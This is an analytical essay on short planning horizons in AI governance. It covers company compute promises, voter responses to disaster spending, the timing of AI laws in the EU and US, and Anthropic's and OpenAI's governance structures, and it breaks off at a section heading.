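OpenAI stopped its riskiest model runs immediately after the July incident. It had earlier promised computing power because of a forecast, but reportedly failed to deliver it in the ten months after the promise. Unlike a forecast of superintelligence by 2030, an incident removes most of the doubt about whether a danger is real, shows which systems need repair, and creates problems that managers can't leave to their successors, such as lawsuits and resignations.

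However, the comparison exaggerates the difference. Stopping a few research runs for two weeks is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a fifth of a company's chips for years. Incidents also make news, while a manager's decision to hire more safety researchers after reading a forecast usually doesn't. OpenAI published its framework in 2023 without waiting for a disaster, so forecasts had some effect on its policies before July 2026.

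The two multi-year promises of computing power are a closer comparison. OpenAI's Superalignment team could only complain or resign when it did not get its promised 20%, whereas Anthropic's suppliers can go to court. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* reports that investors have also lent roughly $35 billion for chips and $15 billion for data centres that Anthropic will use, with partial backing from Broadcom and Google in case the payments stop. These suppliers, lenders and guarantors all have a reason to make sure that Anthropic keeps its promise in 2031, while nobody outside OpenAI had a comparable claim on the 20%.

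A rule tied to a test is more binding than a promise but less binding than a contract. Such a rule worked for OpenAI in August, but Anthropic had a similar commitment to pause and removed it before any test had triggered it. OpenAI has also said it is rewriting its framework.

### Records that would show what a forecast did

Public statements rarely show what a forecast did inside a meeting, but the companies hold several kinds of record that would be more informative.

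A monthly log of how many chips each team requested and received would show whether the Superalignment team got its 20%, and which teams received the chips it was refused. Competition would be the more likely cause of the refusals if those chips went to a product launch that managers had moved forward to answer a rival, while short planning horizons would be more likely if they went to routine product work that could have waited.

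For safety tests, the useful records show when testers received each version of a model, how much time they asked for, any tests they dropped, and when managers first set the launch date. If managers announced that date before the tests began and never moved it, the results probably had little influence. Drafts of the launch decision could show what managers expected competitors to do, and whether they would have waited if those competitors had waited.

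Comparing the spreadsheets behind a company's computing purchases with its safety plans would directly show whether the two are consistent. The spreadsheets must contain assumptions about how useful AI will be in 2028 or 2031. If the finance team assumes that AI will do most office work by 2029 while the safety team plans for 2040, the company is using one forecast to justify spending and another to justify delaying safety work. If both teams use 2029 but the safety plan leaves out accidents after 2027, the company has a shorter planning horizon for risk than for revenue.

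To isolate the effect of planning horizons, a researcher would also need to know when each executive could sell their shares and how each had voted on releases. Even then, the evidence would be weak because each company has only a handful of executives to compare.

Some of this information becomes public. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing, and Anthropic had to reveal its purchase commitments before selling shares. Securities law mainly requires a company to disclose what it owes and might lose, so outsiders learn far more about its forecasts of demand than about its forecasts of harm to other people.

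Even full access to companies' internal records might not show why they made their decisions. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety work was so compartmentalised that staff couldn't tell "what we had promised, if we had done it". Executives also know that lawyers may one day read their minutes, so they may word them carefully. Records of chip allocations, test dates and budgets are harder to rewrite, and would be better evidence than the reasons people gave at the time.

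## Election cycles and the pace of AI law

Governments publish their budgets, votes and laws, so it is easier to check how they treat distant dangers than how AI companies do. John and MacAskill argue that elections reward politicians for benefits that voters can see soon. Suppose a government spends $100 million on flood defences that will prevent $500 million of damage in seven years, and the next election is in three. Voters pay the taxes before the election and benefit after it, so the government may lose votes for building the defences, even though they are worthwhile.

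This argument depends on voters judging a government only by what has already happened to them. Voters who look ahead can reward it for the flood defences straight away, much as investors can pay today for profits they expect in 2035. How much elections shorten politicians' horizons therefore depends on what voters notice and reward.

### How voters respond to disaster spending

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined records of votes, disaster damage and federal spending for more than 3,000 US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They allowed for national swings and compared each county with itself at other elections, so lasting differences between counties could not produce the results.

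When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Federal budgets matched these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

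Yet preparedness was a good investment. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million nationally, reduced damage in the following cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. Including later cycles, Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 per dollar, assuming 4% interest and defences that lose 6% of their value each year. Their standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the $7.37 figure. Both figures are averages, so the next project might return less if the government had already paid for the most urgent ones.

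Despite the study's title, its results give little support to the idea that voters are impatient. Relief had a similar effect on votes whether the researchers counted only the year before the election or all three years before it. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term. They rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not collective relief such as clearing debris. These tests can't rule out impatience altogether, because a project that finishes within one term may not prevent any damage until much later.

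A longer presidential term might therefore change little. A president who served for ten years would be in office for more of the disasters that preparedness makes less severe, but would gain few votes by reducing the damage, because damage had no clear effect on the vote.

Other researchers doubt that voters are indifferent to preparedness. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, legislators wrongly assume that the public prefers relief. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research that attributes opposition mainly to a lack of information about the benefits of preparing. These findings fit the election results if people favour flood defences when surveyed but don't know on election day who paid for them.

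Politicians may be able to make preparedness more visible. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' vote share changed by about 1.9 points more in their favour in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because they could not control for other differences between the counties.

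### When democracies pay now for later benefits

Some governments do impose costs today to solve a problem decades away. The political scientist Alan Jacobs calls such a decision a *policy investment*. Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, summarises the three conditions that Jacobs thinks make one more likely:

1. Politicians are safe enough at the next election to risk annoying some voters.
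2. Political leaders broadly agree that the policy will bring long-term benefits and is unlikely to fail.
3. Well-organised groups, such as employers and trade unions, find the investment acceptable given their other options.

The third and most original condition concerns organised groups. They follow policy much more closely than most voters do, and many care about outcomes well beyond the next election. But Jacobs (2008) argues in *The Politics of When* that a group facing a future cost would rather push it onto someone else than pay to reduce it. The group becomes willing to pay now when other groups are strong enough to stop it from shifting the cost.

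Jacobs uses this idea to explain a puzzle about pensions. By the late 1970s, Britain and the United States both had public pension schemes whose costs would rise as their populations aged. Margaret Thatcher had a large majority and a divided opposition, so she was better placed than any American president to impose costs early. But her 1986 reform cut the pensions of people who would retire much later, and the cuts to the earnings-related scheme did not take full effect until 2010.

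Congress, where many people can block a bill, raised payroll taxes almost at once. The 1977 reform cost contributors more than 0.4% of GDP a year in its first four years. A second reform in 1983 raised taxes and cut benefits by more than 0.5% of GDP a year until 1989, and officials projected that the system would stay solvent until 2060. In Jacobs's account, British employers and the government's other allies could leave the burden to future pensioners, who had little influence over a single-party cabinet. American pensioners had allies in Congress who could block this, so the other groups had to accept some of the cost.

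Two countries are a small sample, and the American pension fund was close to running out of money before both reforms, which may have forced Congress to act. To test that explanation, Jacobs also examines Canada, which raised pension contributions in 1997, when its fund was not due to run out until 2015. The 1983 projection for the American fund proved too optimistic, and the trustees now expect the fund to run short in the early 2030s. The reform still provided decades of extra funding, so a long-range forecast can be wrong by almost thirty years and support a useful decision.

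Wider evidence supports the first condition better than it supports the simple explanation based on election dates. Ogami (2024), in *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism*, reviewed 57 papers. Several found that democracies pass fewer climate or environmental laws around elections. But US House members were more likely to support environmental bills before an election, and a study of Canadian local politicians found that an approaching election did not make them more reluctant to invest in infrastructure.

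The evidence that politicians invest more when their seats are safe is more consistent, though it also has exceptions. *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* compares high-income democracies and links stronger climate policy to proportional voting systems, which make politicians' seats safer, and to regular bargaining between industry and the state, which lets governments compensate those the policy hurts.

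AI safety laws meet the second and third conditions less well than pension reform did. Pension officials could count future pensioners, whereas experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive and disagree even more about how dangerous it will be. Employers and workers who rejected higher pension contributions in 1983 could expect to pay later, but an AI company could leave the public to bear most of the damage from a catastrophe. Jacobs's theory therefore suggests that legislators will pass inexpensive AI rules more easily than rules that require a large sacrifice from the industry.

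California's experience fits this prediction. The bill SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and would have let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

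### From proposal to application

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The law came into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages since. Its first bans took effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models, which include the systems behind chatbots, followed that August. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the EU's member governments added a chapter on those models to the Commission's proposal. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, so if the law had passed faster, it might have barely covered general-purpose models, which it is now best known for regulating.

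The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them. The original rules would have applied in the meantime if the postponement had not become law before the August deadline, according to the compliance guide Agent Liability EU. The postponement appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

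The high-risk rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as toys and medical devices from 2 August 2028. Other duties already apply. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and the grace period for labelling the output of older systems ended on 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). New bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent took effect the same day, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

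American states have moved faster. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In March 2025, New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act, which, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to apply from 1 January 2027.

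The table compares these intervals with OpenAI's releases of whole-number GPT models: GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 in September 2026.

| Law | Proposed | Applies from | Time taken | New GPT generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months | 1 |
| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, original date | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | 2 |
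| The same rules after the postponement | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | 3 so far |
| EU high-risk rules for AI in products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months | 3 so far |
| EU postponement | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months | 0 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 1 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 2 |

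The count depends on how OpenAI numbers its models. During the year that SB 53 took, OpenAI also released GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The count also depends on the starting date, since California took 23 months if SB 1047 is treated as the start. New generations cause more trouble for some laws than for others. A requirement to publish a safety plan can cover GPT-7 as easily as GPT-5, while a law that lists particular uses of AI may need a new chapter when companies invent another kind of system.

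Short-termism doesn't explain the dates of the EU's postponement well. The next European Parliament election is in 2029, so members who wanted to keep the costs away from voters would have had reason to choose a later date. The Commission first wanted to link the start of the rules to the readiness of technical standards, which tell companies how to comply. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the final version replaced that link with fixed dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready. Supporters also defended the changes as a way to protect Europe's competitiveness, which is closer to the argument about rivalry.

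Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are largely cosmetic and mainly bought the EU more time. She objects that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that a delay does not fix this. The postponed rules also have little to do with the catastrophes in long-range forecasts. The chapter on general-purpose models, which includes duties to assess large-scale risks from the most capable ones, kept its 2025 starting date.

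### The US Congress after the November 2026 elections

The United States has no comparable federal law on the most advanced AI models, but the midterm elections made one more likely. Democrats won 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and predicts a sharp increase in state and federal legislation.

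Hashim (2026) wrote *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* for the AI newsletter Transformer the morning after the election. He expected Congress to pass a strong bill in the first few months of 2027 that would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thought it would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act, an existing bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, and would override fewer state laws.

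Like most bills, such a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so with 55 seats the Democrats would need five Republicans. President Trump could then veto it. Even if every Democrat voted to override the veto, they would need 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump has become more likely to sign a bill, because he may blame his advisers for the defeat and AI companies are softening their opposition. He admits that nothing is certain.

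Democrats also disagree among themselves. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the wide range of competing proposals that Democrats put forward before the election. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect these divisions to grow because the party won with many different kinds of candidate.

Committees can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature. WilmerHale expects them to ask AI companies how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards, as well as how the government has handled chip exports and military uses of AI. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and subpoenas are likely soon after committees adopt their rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). Investigations could reveal some of the companies'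 internal records long before a new law takes effect.

The election may also have shortened politicians' horizons. Irwin and colleagues think voters will judge in 2028 whether Congress has done anything about AI, so new policies have to affect people's daily lives within two years. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) likewise argues that her party can't wait until 2028. This pressure encourages Congress to act quickly, but it favours problems that voters can already see. Candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A member of Congress who wants to show results by November 2028 has more reason to work on those than on preventing an accident in 2035.

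Fear of distant dangers has still had some influence. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that in September 2026, senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill prompted largely by an Anthropic researcher's resignation. The researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left over fears that AI would get out of control. His forecast was not new, but his resignation gave senators a recent event to respond to.

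Congress may have only a year or two before public concern about the AI incidents of 2026 fades, as concern about flooding did in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, a year after the hurricane flooded the city, 30% of residents named repairs to the flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. Healy and Malhotra report that by mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their main concern. The two surveys asked different questions, which exaggerates the fall.

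### Short horizons and slow procedures

Short planning horizons and slow procedures can each leave a country unprepared. A legislature with a short horizon gives little weight to anything after the next election, even if it can pass laws quickly. A legislature with slow procedures may take four years to act, even if its members care a great deal about 2035.

Comparing laws on different subjects is one way to tell whether slow procedure or short planning horizons delayed the AI Act. A slow procedure should delay popular measures with immediate benefits as well as precautions against distant dangers, while a short horizon should delay mainly the precautions. The EU's data protection law took six years and four months from proposal to application, almost as long as the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will have taken. Its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms,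 took a little over three years. The AI Act is therefore slow even by European standards, but its delay can be explained without short horizons.

SB 53 is evidence against the idea that short electoral terms prevent action. Members of California's lower house serve two-year terms, yet they helped pass a law on catastrophes that have not happened, and it took effect within a year. But the law requires little of companies, so it does not show that the same legislators would accept a large sacrifice today for a benefit in 2035.

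The two faults can make each other worse. Suppose Congress starts work on a bill in January 2027. At California's speed, the law would apply in January 2028, and representatives could point to it when they stand for re-election that November. At the speed of the EU's high-risk rules, it would apply in August 2033, after three House elections. A slow procedure thus delays even the first visible results past the period a short-sighted politician plans for.

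Legislators can make up for a slow procedure by starting before the evidence is complete and letting officials update the details. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the computing-power threshold above which a model faces stricter duties. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to its definitions every year, although the legislature has to pass them. Legislators can also write rules that take effect when a test produces a certain result, as OpenAI did in its safety framework.

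Faster lawmaking would not help much if legislators cared only about the next election, since it would mostly produce quicker laws on this year's problems. Legislators would need some protection from voters' immediate reactions, or a way to hand decisions to people who have it, such as members of an independent public body.

Speeding up legislation can also make it easier to shift burdens onto other people. Thatcher's government faced few obstacles when it left the cost of pensions to future pensioners. If Congress removed its own obstacles to pass AI laws faster, a well-connected industry might also find it easier to leave its risks to everyone else.

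A precaution can be late even when the law behind it passes quickly. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's flood defences and planned to finish by 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the defences were still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

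## Trusts, charters and founder control at AI companies

Some companies protect their managers from investors, much as a legislature can hand a decision to officials who never face re-election. Anthropic combines several such protections. The main description is in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC on 26 October, before its initial public offering.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This status mainly protects directors from shareholders who would have preferred more profit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon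 Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter seemed to be worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

Public benefit corporation status does much less for the people a company might harm. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with other interests, so someone injured by an AI model could not sue them for breaching it. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. The law therefore allows a board to delay a release for the public's sake but rarely requires it to.

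### Five kinds of share

Anthropic separates votes from profits by issuing five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
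| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, so investors cannot choose most of the board. When the trust began in 2023, it could elect one of five directors, with a second and third to follow as time passed or Anthropic met certain milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the trust to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company.

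The trust has five seats, one of them empty. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the current trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees serve one-year terms, but they elect their own successors, so investors can't use the short terms to pressure them.

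The founders' share keeps investors from outvoting them on everything else, such as shareholder proposals and the election of the other three directors. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the share's votes, so any four of them can outvote the public. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders. Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' share.

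The founders can also give away most of their wealth without losing control. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, roughly 1.4% of the company, and has pledged to donate 80% of their stake. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of it and still have a say over the controlling vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that investors were expecting a $1.5 trillion valuation, at which the remaining 2% would be worth more than $400 million. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, will control how some donated shares are voted. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable agreements that give him the votes of charities that hold Anthropic stock.

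Anthropic employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor, which stops competitors from acquiring votes by hiring them. The employees lose no money, because the shares carry no claim on profits.

### Who can change or enforce the trust

According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust protects Anthropic's purpose from outside investors but not from the people who run the company. The front page of Anthropic's registration statement neither confirms nor rules out this power. It describes the trust as "generally" having authority to elect and remove most directors, and the employees' shares as carrying votes only on "certain limited matters". The claim therefore depends on Mowshowitz's interpretation of the detailed terms.

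Earlier versions of the arrangement offer some support for his view. In 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. But loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the company charter in force in early October 2026 that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's agreement and supermajorities of several share classes. The author presumed that any way to dissolve the trust was in the trust agreement, which was still private.

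Anthropic published that agreement with its registration statement. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can each sue to enforce it. Outside investors can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. The relevant shares exclude the founders' special share and any that trustees own. A tenth of a $1.5 trillion company is worth $150 billion. The required stake would be smaller because non-voting shares don't count, but very few investors could qualify. Nobody has the right to enforce the agreement on behalf of the public.

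The trust can also lose influence without anyone changing its rules. In early October it had filled only three of its four board seats, so its directors made up half of a six-person board. As loops points out, the charter then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. While the seat stayed empty, Amodei and the two directors outside the trust's control could have outvoted the trust's three.

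Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Their special share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares, or for misconduct and similar causes, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). KSL reports that after the share lapses, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time, so an investor would need several elections to take over the board. The trust's share has no expiry date.

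Suppose each founder independently has a 5% chance of leaving each year and nobody replaces those who go. The probability that at least three remain would be 90% after ten years, 49% after twenty and 17% after thirty. On these invented figures, the founders would probably still control general votes if a catastrophe threatened in 2036, but the trust would probably be the more important body by 2056.

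### Who can delay a release

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), on the blog Popular AI, the trust has no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. A few days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, had reported that the trust could block important decisions. The two accounts are compatible if the trust acts mainly through the directors it appoints and can veto decisions directly only in special cases. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains one such case.

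For an ordinary release, a team of specialists first tests whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic then decides whether to release it, delay it, restrict access or withhold it from general use. Sharma writes that under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy inside the company, make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. A board committee on safety and risk helps with oversight. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had appointed both to the board.

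Anthropic's board and trust must both explicitly approve a risk report when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with other developers. The argument is that Anthropic adds relatively little danger because other companies' systems will create much of it anyway. Amodei and his staff can't act on that argument without persuading trustees who gain nothing from the company's sales.

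A veto makes sense here, since a company that wants to release a model anyway can easily blame its rivals. But if a competitor really is about to release an equally dangerous model, a trustee who owns no shares and cares about the next fifty years could still have good reasons to vote to proceed. The rule also leaves room for dispute over when a case relies "heavily" on the comparison. Sharma asks who ensures that Anthropic gets the required approvals before it proceeds, and how the company would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the trust.

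Outside experts have a smaller role. Anthropic plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its risk reports once AI passes a threshold set in the policy. The expert can criticise the reasoning, but the company makes the final judgment. The threshold is AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times their cost. Anthropic also counts it as met if AI progress is twice as fast as before, automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and further acceleration looks likely. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI explained most of the change, which comes close to that description.

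### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, and ABC News reported on 13 November 2026 that the company planned to go public that month. At its expected valuation, it would be the most valuable public benefit corporation. Other listed ones, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller, so there is little experience of how the arrangement works when a delay could cost billions of dollars.

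Critics fear that investors will push Anthropic to release models faster. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come "when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She also wonders whether Anthropic and OpenAI will loosen their models' restrictions as they lose customers to Chinese models that answer almost anything. Going public would add little to this pressure, because private companies also lose money when customers leave.

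Anthropic gives public investors very little power over it. It warned them that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. According to Ya Libnan, it also told them that this structure might lead it to act against its own financial interests in the short, medium or long term. A company that only wanted to protect itself from impatient investors would promise them higher profits later. By including the long term, Anthropic reserves the right to give up some profits for good, so its structure is meant to address harm to people outside the company as well as short horizons.

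Anthropic says it already makes such sacrifices, citing its limited release of Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and its decision not to build image and video generators. The limited release is the better example, since a company short of computing power might skip image generation simply because selling coding tools is more profitable.

Investors without votes can still influence managers by selling their shares. A lower share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduces the value of the stock it gives its staff. Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options. A listing also makes it easier for executives to sell shares, and companies in other industries cut investment when their chief executives gained the chance to sell sooner.

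Founder control has become common. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, newly listed technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control improves decisions, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand it. The figures also measure only shareholders' returns, not effects on anyone else.

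Meta, the owner of Facebook, is a less encouraging example. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him control of the company, and for years Meta resisted activist shareholders' attempts to raise concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. The shareholders wanted more caution than Zuckerberg did, so his independence from them worked against children's safety. Anthropic's founders may be more careful than Zuckerberg, but the public would be relying on their character as well as on the company's structure.

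### OpenAI's board and foundation

OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows how hard it can be for an independent board to use its powers. A non-profit board controlled the company, and most of the directors had no shares in it. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

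OpenAI's board did not cite a danger from a particular model when it fired Altman, so the firing did not directly test whether the board could stop a release. But the board had clear legal authority and still could not make its decision last. Many employees admired Altman, and they also had money at stake, because a planned sale of staff shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees with a large stake in a company's growth may do little to keep it cautious, which is worrying if Mowshowitz is right about the power of Anthropic's staff.

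In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its non-profit, which it renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' profits.

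On paper, this committee has more direct authority over releases than Anthropic's trust does. Public officials can also hold the foundation to its charitable purpose, while only the company, its founders, the trustees and very large investors can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so the people who made a decision could also be the ones checking it.

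The foundation has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. It received about 26% of OpenAI and a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That reward encourages a long planning horizon, but for profit. A catastrophe in 2035 would reduce the foundation's wealth only to the extent that it lowered the value of OpenAI's shares. OpenAI has also filed to go public, which would add outside shareholders.

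### Authority, money and consequences

Sharma, who works on international AI standards, proposes testing any company's safety promises by asking whether someone has the authority to pause, whether the company has the money to sustain the delay, and what happens to managers who bypass the rules.

He wants companies to specify who can stop a release, what evidence triggers the stop and what must change before work resumes. Anyone who overrides a pause should have to record the reasons before the release. Anthropic does fairly well on authority when its chief executive favours a delay, as Amodei did when he postponed the start of training for the next model, but less well when he opposes one. Unless the case depends on the comparison with rivals, the trust would have to persuade its directors to overrule him or appoint new ones, and the board might then have to dismiss him. Trustees may hesitate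 to start that process because OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and he was reinstated within days.

Sharma suggests that finance chiefs model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. Anthropic's computing commitments for the first 12 months come to $70.7 billion, or about $17 billion for 90 days. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing. If a delayed model cost Anthropic a third of the roughly $17 billion in revenue it earned in the third quarter of 2026, it would lose less than $6 billion, or about 4% of that cash. Even a full quarter without revenue would leave it with well over $100 billion, provided its costs stayed the same and it could still meet its other obligations.

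Anthropic could therefore survive one long delay, so fear of running out of cash would be a weak excuse for refusing it. Repeated delays would be harder to survive, because the company needs rapid growth to pay for the computing power it has already ordered. A delay that let a competitor win major customers could cost far more than the lost quarter.

Anthropic's governance is weakest in the consequences managers face for breaking safety rules. Sharma recommends that companies promptly report any bypass to the responsible board committee, draw up a plan to correct it and set clear penalties for unauthorised overrides. Anthropic's trust can replace directors, but that is a drastic response to a missed test or a late approval. None of the company's five share classes reduces a manager's reward if the manager breaks a safety rule.

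### Independence and a longer planning horizon

Anthropic's trust and founders' share change who can dismiss or outvote the people in charge, but they don't hold anyone accountable for what happens in 2036. Neither requires anyone to wait ten years before selling shares, or to return shares after a serious accident. A founder whom investors can't dismiss or outvote can use that freedom to prepare for 2050 or to compete over next month's launch.

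Independence should matter most when the people in charge already want to act on a long-range forecast and investors would otherwise stop them. Anthropic may be such a case, since Amodei has warned repeatedly about severe dangers. But if a majority of the founders came to think the danger was exaggerated, the same share would protect them from investors who disagreed. The trustees could respond by changing the board, so their willingness to confront the founders matters at least as much as their freedom from financial interests.

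None of these arrangements binds a competitor. Even trustees who owned no shares and had no fear of dismissal would still have to choose between approving a release they considered dangerous and waiting while other developers continued. They could make that choice more honestly than an executive with a bonus at stake, but they would need a rule that also covered the other developers to avoid having to make it.

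## How public institutions have committed to long-run goals

A government can make a rule that covers every AI developer, but the next government can repeal it. Ministers faced the same problem with inflation, carbon emissions and flood defences long before many people worried about AI. They have tried to solve it with *commitment devices*, arrangements that make it hard or impossible to abandon a plan. Some have lasted through several changes of government, while others disappeared within a few years.

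### Central banks and surprise inflation

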